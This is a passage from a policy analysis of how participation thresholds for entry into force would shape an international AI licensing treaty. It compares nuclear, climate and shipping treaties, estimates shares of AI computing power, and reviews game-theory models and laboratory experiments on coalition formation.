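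Article 1 also forbids a party to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to do what the treaty prohibits. That includes nuclear-armed states that have not joined. Article 5 obliges parties to enforce the rules, with criminal penalties, against people on their territory. If a company in Ireland, which is a party, began making parts for French warheads, the Irish government would have to stop it, even though France is not a party.

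Most parties had little to give up. UNIDIR noted before the adoption that the treaty might not impose burdensome new duties on states without nuclear weapons, because the NPT and regional treaties already barred them from acquiring any. The more demanding new obligations concern the harm nuclear weapons have done to people and land. Parties such as Kazakhstan and Kiribati, where other states once tested bombs, must help victims under their jurisdiction and take steps to clean up contaminated areas. Parties that are able to must help these affected states.

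Entry into force also started a cycle of meetings, the first two of which UNODA summarises. In Vienna in June 2022, the parties adopted an action plan, created a scientific advisory group of up to 15 members and set deadlines for any nuclear-armed state that joined to disarm. In New York at the end of 2023, they began consultations on states' security concerns and agreed to work towards having a trust fund for victims and the environment ready at their third meeting. When they met in March 2025, the parties did not set up the fund.

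The first Review Conference, at which the parties assess the treaty as a whole, ran from 30 November to 4 December 2026 in New York, with Xolisa Mabhongo of South Africa presiding. It adopted a political declaration and nine decisions, all by consensus (see *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) in Arete News, a site that covers international organisations). Governments agreed to create an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but they again put off the trust fund that would pay for this help in the long run. Money is an obvious weakness of a treaty without the powerful states. The United States, China, Japan and Germany, the largest contributors to the UN's regular budget, are outside it.

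In the declaration, the treaty's members attacked "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies" and called on every other state to join, as Jiji Press reported in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). Almost six years after the treaty entered into force, they also expressed alarm that states were relying more on nuclear deterrence and modernising their arsenals.

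### States and investors outside the treaty

No nuclear-armed state has signed or joined the treaty, although Article 4 sets out how such states can join. No NATO member has signed or joined either, and neither have Japan, Australia or South Korea, which rely on American nuclear weapons for protection. Austria, Ireland and Malta are the only parties in the European Union.

Supporters expected this and hoped for slower, indirect effects. When the fiftieth state ratified, the British organisation Article 36 predicted, in *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons set to enter into force*, that the treaty would stigmatise the weapons over time and that its ban on assistance could affect investment in the companies that make them.

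The evidence that the treaty influenced investors is thin. In January 2018 ABP, the largest Dutch pension fund, announced that it would stop investing in makers of nuclear weapons. The treaty's adoption six months earlier may have influenced that decision, but the treaty was still three years from entering into force and the Dutch government had voted against it. Other funds acted before the treaty existed. UNIDIR's guide of June 2017 cites the ethical guidelines of Norway's government pension fund, and Norway has never signed the treaty. Campaigners had asked the conference for an explicit ban on financing, but the treaty does not contain one. The cluster munitions treaty has a similar ban on assistance, and campaigners counted about 40 parties to it that had declared investment to be prohibited and at least ten that had passed laws against it. Such laws would be much better evidence that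 the nuclear ban affects investment than the announcements of individual funds, which have many reasons to sell.

US allies have sometimes attended the parties' meetings as observers. The final text requires the parties to invite outside states, which the first draft only allowed, and it makes observers pay a share of the costs. Germany, Norway and Belgium, all members of NATO, attended the meetings of 2022 and 2023. At the first, Germany said that it could not join because membership would conflict with NATO's nuclear deterrence. All three stayed away in 2025. Australia has kept attending, and its observer in 2026 was the deputy speaker of its lower house, according to the newsletter of the Japanese campaigner Kawasaki (2026).

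Attendance like this shows that a government is willing to listen, but no ally of a nuclear-armed state has gone on to sign. The retreat of the three NATO members after 2023 suggests that attendance depends more on the security situation in Europe than on anything the parties do. Kawasaki also describes a debate in Japan about loosening its long-standing rule against allowing nuclear weapons onto its territory, which would take the country further from the treaty. Afina and colleagues warned in 2017 that the treaty's authority would not automatically change how the holdouts behaved, and that forecast has held up well.

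### The objections and the replies

Britain gave its reasons on the day the talks opened. It argued that a ban would not by itself improve international security or build trust between nuclear-armed states, and would not solve the technical problems of verifying disarmament (the UK government's *A step-by-step approach to global nuclear disarmament is what we need* (2017)). It preferred gradual steps within existing institutions. Supporters could easily answer that the two steps the nuclear-weapon states usually named first, bringing the test ban into force and negotiating a ban on producing material for bombs, had both languished since the 1990s, as Afina and colleagues note.

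The critics had a better case on verification. The treaty relies on the International Atomic Energy Agency to check that parties without nuclear weapons do not divert civilian material to make them. For a state that disarms, it requires only that the parties designate an authority to negotiate and verify the process. A government considering disarmament would want to know how its rivals' disarmament would be checked, though the negotiators could hardly have designed detailed inspections of nuclear arsenals when the states that owned them refused to attend.

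Critics also feared that the ban would weaken the NPT by giving dissatisfied states another treaty to focus on. Sergio Duarte, a former UN disarmament chief, replied in a paper for ISODARCO, an international school on disarmament, that the damage came from the nuclear-armed states' failure to negotiate disarmament as they had promised in Article VI of the NPT. Both claims are hard to test because the NPT's review conferences were already breaking down over other disputes before 2017. The new treaty at least leaves its parties' NPT duties intact and requires them to keep the inspections they had already accepted.

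The United States, Britain and France said in a joint statement on the day the ban was adopted that they did not intend ever to join it, that it was incompatible with nuclear deterrence, and that they would not accept any claim that it reflected or contributed to the development of customary international law. Russia and China joined them in a similar statement in October 2018.

The remark about customary law was a legal precaution. A state can usually claim exemption from a customary rule if it objects openly and consistently while the rule is forming, so silence would have carried a small risk. In practice the five hardly needed the protection, because nine states keep nuclear weapons and some thirty more rely on an ally's, which makes it very difficult to call abstaining from them a general practice. Supporters mostly argue instead that the treaty stigmatizes nuclear weapons. Article 36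 describes entry into force as one step in building a norm that will not change policy overnight. This is a reasonable account of how norms grow, but it gives no date by which anyone could say that the treaty had failed.

China's signature on the 2018 statement is relevant to an AI treaty. China has long called for complete disarmament and often presents itself as the most restrained of the nuclear powers, yet it refused a text written by other states that would have bound it to disarm.

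### Comparing the two nuclear treaties

| | Test ban (CTBT) | Nuclear weapons ban (TPNW) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | No nuclear explosions | No nuclear weapons, and no help to those who have them |
| Condition | 44 named states | Any 50 states |
| Opened for signature | 24 September 1996 | 20 September 2017 |
| Total about three years later | 51 (October 1999) | 50 (October 2020) |
| Latest total | 179 (July 2026) | 74 (March 2026) |
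| Nuclear-armed states that have ratified | Britain and France | None |
| In force | No | Since January 2021 |
| Own monitoring network | 307 certified facilities | None |

Both treaties collected about 50 ratifications in roughly three years, but only one is in force because their entry-into-force clauses differ.

The comparison with the test ban is much weaker as evidence about which states join. All five nuclear-weapon states signed the test ban on its first day and none has signed the nuclear weapons ban (TPNW), but this does not show that a named-state clause attracts powerful states or that a count repels them. In both cases their attitude to the treaty came first and shaped the clause. The nuclear powers helped to write the test ban, and some of them demanded its clause, whereas they boycotted the TPNW talks before anyone had proposed a number. The duties also differ enormously. A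 government that ends nuclear testing keeps its arsenal, but a party to the TPNW must give it up, and it is hard to imagine any condition for entry into force that would have persuaded Russia or the United States to do that.

The two cases also cannot settle whether legal force changes behaviour. States have almost stopped testing under the test ban, which is not in force, while the nuclear-armed states go on modernising their weapons despite the TPNW, which is. But the treaties require different things, and most of the nuclear powers had already stopped testing, or were about to, when the test ban opened for signature. The test ban's monitoring network also makes a secret explosion risky. The TPNW has nothing comparable, and UNIDIR found that no delegation in March 2017 wanted more than a small support unit. Entry into force has given the TPNW's parties binding duties and regular meetings,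 but the test ban is far better equipped to monitor states that have not joined.

The Geneva negotiators could take some encouragement from the TPNW, which shows that a treaty can take effect despite a boycott by the most powerful states and lobbying against it by at least one of them. Its timetable is a less reliable guide, because its first fifty members renounced weapons that they did not have and in most cases had already promised not to acquire. Canada and Japan, which never joined the TPNW, would have to license AI training that their companies want to do, and both depend on the United States for their security. Ratifying would be much easier for states with no large AI developers. Thirty of them could bring the Geneva treaty into force on their own, but there would then be almost no AI training for it to license.

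## Thresholds weighted by emissions, wealth or computing power

Drafters can add a weighted condition to the required number of ratifications so that thirty states with no AI developers cannot bring the treaty into force alone. This avoids naming any country. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer had such a condition, as did the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement on climate change.

Under a weighted threshold, a state can gain a veto it did not have at first, because each refusal by another state reduces the share that can still stay out without blocking entry into force. If the threshold is 60 percent, states holding up to 40 percent can stay out, so a state with 25 percent gains a veto once others holding more than 15 percent have refused.

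A minimum number of members and a minimum share of emissions, wealth or computing power serve different purposes. In 2025 the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) was preparing the statute of a centre to advise poorer countries on investment disputes. Its background paper *Thresholds for entry into force of the Statute of the Advisory Centre* (2025) explains that a minimum of about 20 ratifications would show political commitment, while a minimum total of members' contributions would cover the budget of $4.5 million. In one scenario, 21 members reach that total because eight come from the two groups that pay most. In another, no state from those groups joins, and 38 members are needed. A contribution threshold therefore lets a larger number of small contributors replace the large ones, which a list of named states would not allow.

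### How Russia became indispensable to the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol, adopted on 11 December 1997, limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries. Under Article 25, at least 55 parties to the UN climate convention had to ratify the protocol before it could enter into force. These had to include industrialised countries that together produced at least 55 percent of all industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Developing countries counted towards the 55 ratifications, but their emissions did not count towards the 55 percent.

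The United States had produced 36.1 percent of the 1990 total, Russia 17.4 percent, Japan 8.5 percent and Germany 7.4 percent. The treaty could enter into force without states that together had produced up to 45 percent, so at first not even the United States could block it alone.

President Clinton never sent the Kyoto Protocol to the Senate, which had already opposed any agreement without new limits on developing countries. The Bush administration rejected it in March 2001. The United States accounted for 36.1 of the 45 percentage points of emissions that could stay outside the protocol without blocking it, which left 8.9. Russia held almost twice that much. Without Russia and the United States, the industrialised countries could reach only 46.5 percent, even if all the others ratified. Japan's share was slightly too small to block the protocol alone, but Japan and Canada could have blocked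 it together.

Russia had little to fear from the protocol itself. *Russia and the Kyoto Protocol* (Henry and Sundstrom, 2007) describes how Russia had insisted on 1990, before its industry collapsed, as the baseline for its emissions limit. By 2000 its emissions were about 30 percent below that limit, so it could hope to sell the unused allowance to other countries. Estimates from 2001 put the possible income at $4 billion to $35 billion a year. President Putin's economic adviser, Andrei Illarionov, warned that the limit would strangle growth, but most economists disagreed. One group calculated that even if the Russian economy doubled by 2012, emissions would reach only 86 percent of the limit.

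In April 2002 Putin announced that Russia would soon move towards ratifying the Kyoto Protocol, but he then delayed for more than two years. Henry and Sundstrom think he was waiting for clearer evidence about the costs and for rewards from other governments, and that he had reason to keep those governments unsure whether Russia would ratify.

Russia had already received its first reward at the climate conference in Marrakesh in the autumn of 2001. Countries could earn credits for the carbon that their managed forests absorbed, up to a national cap, and Russia had asked the UNFCCC, the climate convention's governing conference, for higher values based on its own experts' data. UNFCCC's *Forest management activities under Article 3.4 of the Kyoto Protocol* (2001), a draft decision of 9 November, set Russia's cap at 25 megatonnes of carbon a year. UNFCCC's *Décision 12/CP.7* (2001), the final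 text adopted the next day, set it at 33 megatonnes. That equals 121 megatonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or about 5 percent of Russia's 1990 emissions. Both versions carried a footnote presenting the new number as the correction of an error. Russia did not need these credits to comply, so their value depended on finding buyers, and the United States, the largest potential buyer, had just rejected the protocol.

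The second reward was EU support for Russia's bid to join the World Trade Organization (WTO), which required the EU's agreement. In April 2004 an analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2004), an American think tank, proposed that Putin offer ratification and higher domestic gas prices in exchange for that agreement. On 21 May, at a summit in Moscow, the EU signed a protocol supporting Russian membership. Putin told reporters that the EU had "met us halfway" and that Russia would speed up ratification, according to the German broadcaster DW.

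The WTO deal with the EU required Russia to double its domestic gas price in stages by 2010, because the EU regarded the low price as a subsidy, according to India Environment Portal's *Conditional support*. Agence Europe's *Satisfaction after agreement on WTO accession, although unlikely before 2006* (2004) reported that the EU still got less on energy than it had wanted. It is hard to judge how much of the EU's flexibility was in return for Russia's support for Kyoto, since the trade talks had been going on for six years and the EU had its own reasons to finish them. A strategist at a Moscow bank called it a clear trade, and Putin came close to admitting that it was. Russia did not join the WTO until 2012.

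Russia submitted its ratification of the Kyoto Protocol in November 2004, and the protocol entered into force on 16 February 2005 with 128 parties, as UN News' *Russia hands Annan ratification of Kyoto climate pact* reported. The German environment agency, Umweltbundesamt, records that the protocol had enough countries very early and that Russia raised the share of emissions to 61.6 percent. Without Russia's 17.4 points, the share was about 44 percent, well short of the emissions threshold.

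The other countries' targets loosened as well. McLean and Stone, in *The Kyoto Protocol*, cite estimates that the average target rose from 96.6 percent of 1990 emissions at Kyoto to 101 percent after Marrakesh, once forest and land credits were counted. Their statistical tests did not find that governments facing more resistance to ratification at home had won easier targets. Russia nonetheless used the threat of not ratifying very effectively. Its leverage most likely came from the entry-into-force clause, since opposition at home did not help other countries in the same way.

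### The Paris Agreement and the ballast water convention

The Paris Agreement of 2015 kept the thresholds of 55 parties and 55 percent of emissions, but applied the percentage to world emissions instead of those of industrialised countries. In the climate secretariat's list, China had about 20 percent and the United States about 18 percent. The rest of the world had 62 percent and could in principle have reached the threshold without either of them, but would again have needed Russia, which had 7.5 percent.

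Nobody had to bring the Paris Agreement into force without China and the United States. They joined together in September 2016, and the agreement entered into force on 4 November, less than eleven months after its adoption. The broader measure of emissions helped by spreading the weight across more countries, but it explains little of the speed, because the two largest emitters had decided to join early.

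The United States has left the agreement twice since then, most recently in January 2026, and the agreement has stayed in force. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty does not normally end because its membership falls below the level needed for entry into force. A weighted condition therefore protects the parties only at the beginning. If a Canadian government accepted AI licensing because the United States had joined, the entry-into-force clause would not end Canada's obligations when the United States left.

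Shipping treaties often weight states by the tonnage of the ships that fly their flags. To enter into force, the International Maritime Organization's 2004 convention on ballast water needed ratification by 30 states with a combined 35 percent of the world's merchant tonnage. It reached 30 states years before it reached the required tonnage. In late 2015 new ratifications brought the total so close to 35 percent that the organisation had to recheck the fleet figures before announcing that the convention still fell short. Finland, which has a small fleet, brought the tonnage above the threshold when it joined in September 2016, and the convention entered into force a year later.

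The last state to ratify can demand concessions only when no other state can take its place. Finland and Russia each supplied the missing share, but Finland was in a much weaker bargaining position because many other states could have supplied it instead, including Panama, which then had the largest fleet and joined a few weeks later.

### The superpowers' shares

Computing power is the most obvious thing to weigh for an AI treaty, because the largest training runs need enormous numbers of specialised chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, uses customs records to estimate where those chips go. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves about 18 percent for all other countries.

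Output and population are the main alternatives. The table uses the International Monetary Fund's October 2025 estimates of 2025 output, at market exchange rates, and the United Nations' population projections for the same year, all rounded. The last three columns show the highest threshold that states could meet if every country except the United States and China ratified.

| Measure | United States | China | Neither joins | Only China joins | Only the United States joins |
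|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing power added since 2022 | 72% | 10% | 18% | 28% | 90% |
| Economic output | 26% | 17% | 57% | 74% | 83% |
| Population | 4% | 17% | 79% | 96% | 83% |

Whether the United States and China can block the treaty depends on what the threshold measures. A treaty could require ratification by countries with half of the world's output or population and still enter into force without either of them, at least on paper. If the threshold is a share of computing power, anything above 18 percent requires at least one of them to ratify. Above 28 percent, the treaty cannot enter into force without the United States, even if China and every other country ratify, and above 90 percent it needs both.

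A clause requiring ratification by states with half of the world's AI computing power would therefore look impartial but have the same effect as naming the United States. Washington would have a veto and China would not, because the United States could meet the requirement by itself. If the Geneva negotiators copied the Paris Agreement's formula of 55 states and 55 percent of emissions, but applied the percentage to computing power, the treaty would enter into force after the United States and any 54 other states ratified it. Some middle powers might accept that as protection for their own companies, but they would be giving the US Senate the same power it has over the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

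A low threshold on computing power is easier to justify. A 15 percent threshold would require 15 of the other countries' 18 points, so any state with more than a sixth of their combined capacity could hold up the treaty as Russia did. A 5 percent threshold would require only 5 points, so a state would need nearly three-quarters of that capacity to block the treaty alone. Such a rule would still prevent thirty states without data centres from bringing the treaty into force by themselves. It would not protect its parties' industries from American or Chinese competition, but neither would any other threshold that the middle powers can reach alone.

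### Two coalitions and a rule of 20 percent

Under one proposal, a treaty among middle powers would take effect once its members held at least 20 percent of world output and 20 percent of world population. Countries other than the United States and China together hold far more than that, but an actual coalition can fall well short of the thresholds.

If the European Union and its 27 members ratified along with Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia, the 32 states would meet the Geneva treaty's threshold of thirty. These countries are wealthy and have capable regulators, and most of them have worked together on technology policy.

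| Ratifying states | Share of world output | Share of world population | Meets 20/20? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea, Australia | 30% | 9% | No, too few people |
| The same with Brazil | 32% | 12% | No, too few people |
| The same with India instead of Brazil | 34% | 27% | Yes |
| India, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil only | 7% | 30% | No, too little output |

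The wealthy coalition has one and a half times the output the rule requires but less than half the required population. Adding Brazil, with about 213 million people, would hardly change this, while India, with almost 1.5 billion, would be enough by itself to meet the population requirement. For a coalition of populous developing countries, the output requirement is harder to meet.

India would not have a formal veto, because Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria and Pakistan could together bring the wealthy coalition to 21 percent of the world's population. But the coalition would then have to persuade four governments instead of one, so India could ask for a lot in return for joining. It could not complain, however, that the treaty had singled it out, as it did about the test ban.

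Whether the rule should include population depends on the rule's purpose. If the members want to put economic pressure on the superpowers, output is the better measure, and a coalition with 30 percent of output already has a large market. The population requirement would delay that coalition for months or years while American and Chinese companies trained new models. The argument for the requirement is political, because a treaty that began as an agreement among rich countries might struggle to attract other countries later, and China could easily dismiss it as a Western project.

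Neither half of the rule measures control over AI. India and the wealthy coalition together would account for a third of the world's output and more than a quarter of its population, but at most 18 percent of its AI computing power, and probably less.

### Disputed figures and moving shares

Estimates of computing power depend heavily on the method. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), using Epoch AI's figures, puts China's share at about 10 percent by performance but 18 percent by number of chips, because China relies on weaker chips. An earlier Epoch AI measure, covering large clusters of chips in May 2025, gave China 15 percent and the United States about three-quarters. That left only about 10 percent for the rest of the world, so a threshold of 15 percent would be out of its reach by this measure, though another method makes it look attainable.

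Countries' shares also change if computing power is counted by owner. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which leaves out smuggled chips. Five American companies owned 71 percent. If one of them builds a data centre in Ontario, the chips count for Canada by location and for the United States by ownership. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a machine's location does not determine who uses it, since customers can rent many of these machines over the internet. For a treaty on licensing training runs, location is the most sensible measure, because Canada can enforce its law in Ontario whoever owns or rents the hardware.

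Smuggling makes the Chinese figures particularly uncertain. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, interprets the gap as a sign of smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total. If the estimate for the rest is right, China could have the equivalent of 1.6 million to 2.9 million H100s. The US Federal Reserve (2026) treats data on Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems.

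The American share is so large in every version that no plausible correction of these errors would let the rest of the world reach 50 percent. The errors become serious if negotiators choose a threshold close to the middle powers' combined share.

The shares also change while governments are ratifying. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If that continued for three years after the treaty's adoption, chips from before the adoption would supply about 6 percent of the world's capacity. 何 reports that the United States took 78 percent of new capacity in the first half of 2026. If that share persisted and China kept a tenth, the other countries' share would fall from 18 towards 12 percent, and a 15 percent threshold could become impossible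 for them to meet even though no state had changed its position on the treaty.

A fixed reference year solves this problem. Kyoto used 1990, and each country's weight was the figure it had reported by the day of adoption. Paris used the latest figures that countries had reported by its adoption. Under either rule, a later boom or recession could not change a state's weight. But the weights become outdated. Russia's emissions had fallen by almost a third by 2000, yet until 2004 it bargained with a weight based on its Soviet-era emissions in 1990. An AI treaty that used shares from 2027 would at least keep its threshold attainable, though by 2030 those shares might be a poor guide to who was training the largest models.

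Someone must also certify that the ratifying states have met the condition. UNCITRAL's paper warns that calculating members' financial contributions falls outside the Secretary-General's usual work as depositary. It suggests that an interim secretariat could supply verified figures, but questions whether such a body should have any say in entry into force.

Kyoto avoided most of this difficulty because the conference had published a table of every reporting country's emissions, and the Secretary-General only had to add up the percentages. The table had gaps. Ukraine, for example, accepted an emissions limit but had not reported its 1990 emissions in time, so its ratification added nothing to the share. The Geneva conference could attach a similar table to the AI treaty, but the United States and China would be unlikely to report their computing power to a meeting they had boycotted. The negotiators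 would have to adopt an outside estimate, such as Epoch AI's, and settle their arguments about it before the vote. Output and population are easier to use because international bodies already publish figures for nearly every country. The negotiators would still have to specify whether to measure output at market exchange rates or adjust it for local prices, which would cut the wealthy coalition's share from 30 percent to about 23 percent.

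The European Union needs a separate rule because it can join treaties alongside its members. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the EU's ratification did not count in addition to theirs. UNCITRAL's draft would let such an organisation's ratification count towards the threshold. In a treaty weighted by output, the drafters would have to decide whether the EU's ratification added its full 18 percent of world output or each member's share counted only after its own parliament approved the treaty. If the text did not settle this, the wealthy coalition could not be sure whether it had 30 percent or 12 percent, and a company facing its first licence requirement would have good reason to argue that the treaty was not yet in force.

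## What models and experiments say about participation thresholds

Real treaties differ in so many ways that researchers cannot isolate the effect of a participation threshold by studying their histories. Economists have tried to isolate it with small mathematical models and with experiments in which students play games for money. Most of this work concerns climate treaties, but the same reasoning applies wherever each state bears the burden of its own restraint and all states share the benefit.

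### Ten equal states

Suppose that ten identical states could each restrain their AI developers. Each state that does so loses 4, in arbitrary units, and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1. If only one state does so, it gets 1 − 4 = −3. If all ten do, each gets 10 − 4 = 6, but any one of them could get 9 by leaving the effort to the other nine. Every state has the same incentive, so none restrains its developers and all get 0. Economists call a shared benefit of this kind a public good, and a state that enjoys it without contributing a free rider.

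The ten states could write a treaty that binds its members only once seven have joined. When six have ratified, a seventh gets 7 − 4 = 3 by ratifying and 0 by refusing, because its refusal keeps the treaty out of force. It therefore ratifies. The threshold works because it makes each of the seven necessary for the treaty to take effect. An eighth state would get 8 − 4 = 4 by joining but 7 by staying out, so membership stops at seven.

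| Threshold | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 30 |
| 7 | 3 | 7 | 42 |
| 10 | 6 | no outsiders | 60 |

The model does not determine which seven states join. Each state would rather be one of the three outsiders, so each has a reason to delay and hope that seven others join.

A threshold of ten removes that temptation and gives the best total. It also gives every state a veto, as the test ban did for 44 states. If one state's cost were 12 instead of 4, it would get 10 − 12 = −2 by joining, so it would refuse and all ten would get 0. With a threshold of nine, the other nine would still join and get 9 − 4 = 5 each.

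The nine could instead keep the threshold at ten and pay the reluctant state a little over 2 to join, which they could easily afford out of their gains of 6 each. But then a state whose true cost was 4 would have good reason to claim it was 12, and Russia's long hesitation over Kyoto suggests how profitable such uncertainty can be.

The stability of the seven-member treaty also depends on the model's assumption that the treaty lapses if a member withdraws, leaving that member with 0. A real treaty normally stays in force after a withdrawal, so a state could ratify, help bring the treaty into force, then withdraw and get 6 instead of 3. To prevent this, the drafters would have to add a clause suspending the duties whenever membership fell below seven.

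Members might not enforce even that clause. The six remaining members would still get 6 − 4 = 2 each by carrying on, so they would be tempted to waive the suspension, and a state that foresaw this would leave. The same reasoning applies to the next departure. Departures stop at five members, because if one of the five left, the other four would get 4 − 4 = 0 each and gain nothing by continuing.

### What economists have assumed and found

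This credibility problem is central to the work of the economist Scott Barrett. His *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) assumes that no outside authority can enforce a treaty, so staying in must suit each member. One of its two models determines the number of members, the treaty's terms and outsiders' behaviour together. The other lets states interact indefinitely and allows only punishments that they would not later agree to drop. In both, Barrett found that treaties can do little when many countries share the resource. The ten-state model shows how this can happen, because with 190 states and the same costs and benefits, the group that could hold together without a binding threshold would still have only five members.

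The size of that group depends on the problem. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) uses a model with the same linear structure as the ten-state example and proves that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation. But "small" can mean fewer than three countries for some problems and as many as 200 for others, so the result is no reason to prefer small treaties in general.

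Black, Levi and de Meza (1993) examined how the best ratification threshold varies with the number of countries and the distribution of benefits among them. They found that it changes fairly little, and that having many potential members may improve a treaty's prospects. Barrett's conclusion seems opposite because he asked what states can sustain when each is free to leave, while Black and colleagues asked what happens when a ratification threshold determines whether anyone acts.

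In *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties* (2009), Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice let countries choose the threshold before deciding whether to join. In their three-stage game, some countries form a treaty with a binding threshold and others stay out. The 2003 version of the paper uses this result to explain why governments that do not intend to sign still agree to such a rule. In the ten-state example, an outsider gets 7 when the threshold is seven but only 5 when it is five, so it votes for the higher threshold. A future free rider may therefore push for an ambitious clause, so its enthusiasm in the negotiations is poor evidence that it will ratify.

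These models mostly assume that states know what everyone gains and loses, but real governments don't. A threshold can also help with this uncertainty. *Reaching for the Threshold (2025)*, a study of multilateral treaties in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, treats thresholds as a way to deal with uncertainty about whether other states will cooperate. With a threshold, a government can ratify early without the risk of acting almost alone.

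Uncertainty also makes long lists of required states much riskier than they look. If each of 44 named states independently had a 95 percent chance of ratifying, the chance that all 44 would ratify would be only about 10 percent. If a treaty instead needed any 30 of 70 states, and each had an even chance of ratifying, it would enter into force about 90 percent of the time. Governments do not decide independently, so the real odds would differ.

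### Eight small states and two large ones

Two countries do most of the frontier AI training, so a model with ten equal states fits AI poorly. Suppose instead that eight of the ten states are small. When a small state restrains itself, it lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises every state's payoff, including its own, by only 0.1, because it trains few advanced models. If all eight join and the two large states stay out, each small state gets 0.8 − 1 = −0.2.

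No threshold can make this treaty work. A threshold can make one state's decision determine whether the treaty takes effect, but that helps only if the completed group is better off than it was without a treaty. Suppose instead that each large state's restraint were worth 2 to everyone. In a treaty of all ten, a small state would gain 0.8 from the small states' restraint and 4 from the large states', and give up 1 through its own, for a net gain of 3.8. In a treaty of only the eight small states, it would lose 0.2. This is why a clause requiring the United States and China to join before the treaty takes effect is tempting.

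A treaty among the eight middle powers is worthwhile only for duties whose value does not depend on the United States and China. Suppose that licensing also protects a country's own hospitals and power grid from badly tested systems, and that this protection is worth 0.3 to that country. Each of the eight now gains 0.8 + 0.3 − 1 = 0.1, so the treaty is worth having, whereas a state acting alone would still lose 0.6. The treaty achieves something that national laws would not when the benefit at home is between 0.2 and 0.9. Below 0.2 the treaty would fail, and above 0.9 each state would act without one.

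A cap on how capable new models may become probably falls below that range. Japan gains little safety by declining to build a system if a company in Texas then releases it. Rules on how hospitals or banks use AI are better candidates, as are shared testing and incident reporting, because a regulator in Tokyo can use a Canadian incident report even if the United States has not joined.

The type of threshold also matters more when states differ. Weikard, Wangler and Freytag (2015), in *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries*, studied the choice of threshold among unequal countries when any country could join. The eight small states can then meet a threshold of eight countries, just as any other eight could, although a group that included both large states would achieve far more.

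The formal analysis in *Inducing Cooperation through Weighted Voting and Veto Power* supports giving reluctant states more than their share of influence. It considers committees in which cooperation is voluntary and finds that groups with the least incentive to take part should get extra voting weight, and in some cases a veto. That veto covers the decisions of a body the group has joined, so it gives a superpower a reason to join. A veto over the treaty's entry into force would instead reward a superpower for staying out.

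### How people behave in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments show that many people mind when free riders earn more than they do. If people cared only about their own earnings, seven players in the ten-state game would accept 3 each even though the three free riders got 7 each.

*Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009) reports an experiment in which students in Amsterdam played 20 rounds in fixed groups of four. Each player received 20 points a round and could put any number of them into a common pool. In one version, every point in the pool gave each of the four players 0.4 points. Before contributing, players could volunteer for an organisation whose members had to contribute all their points. The organisation formed only if all the volunteers then voted for it, and it cost 2 points to run.

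Three volunteers were enough to make the organisation profitable. Each of them would earn about 23.3 points, compared with 20 if nobody contributed, while the fourth player would earn 44. Yet groups of three approved the organisation only 23 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for groups of four. Players lost less by refusing than these payoffs suggest, because they still made some voluntary contributions when the organisation failed and earned about 22.5 points on average. But even when the pool returned 0.65 points and three members stood to gain far more, groups of three approved the organisation only 37 percent of the time.

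With the lower return, average contributions were 10.6 points in groups that could form an organisation and 5.0 in groups that could not. With the higher return, the difference was small and not statistically significant.

McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011), in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, came closer to treaty-making by letting players choose the threshold. Their 72 subjects played 20 rounds in groups of six. Each group first voted on how many members an agreement needed, and the most popular number won. The players then decided in turn whether to join, seeing how many others had joined or refused. Each member contributed 10 points, and each contribution returned about 4.5 points to everyone in the group.

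When all six contributions were useful, the groups chose a threshold of six in 72 percent of rounds, and once they had chosen it, the agreement nearly always formed. Subjects earned 87.5 percent of the maximum.

In the other version, contributions after the third returned nothing, so the best agreement had three members and three free riders. Groups chose a threshold of three in about half the rounds, and fewer than half of those agreements formed. In 18 of the 31 failures, the player who blocked the agreement had voted for the threshold of three. In about a quarter of rounds, groups required all six players to join, although the last three contributions were wasted. A member typically earned 3.5 points more than with no agreement, whether the agreement had three members or six, so the larger agreement only removed the free riders' advantage. Earnings fell to 68.7 percent of the maximum.

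McEvoy and colleagues explain this with a standard model of inequality aversion. A player's satisfaction is their own payoff minus a penalty. The penalty is the average amount by which the other players are ahead, multiplied by α, which measures how much the player dislikes being behind. In their three-member agreement, a player with α above about 0.58 would prefer no agreement.

The same formula applies to the ten equal states. With a threshold of five, each member gains 1 while five outsiders are each 4 ahead, so an α of 0.45 is enough to make a member refuse. With a threshold of seven, refusal takes an α of 2.25. Resentment thus most easily defeats treaties that barely benefit their members, and setting the threshold a few members above the break-even point gives some protection.

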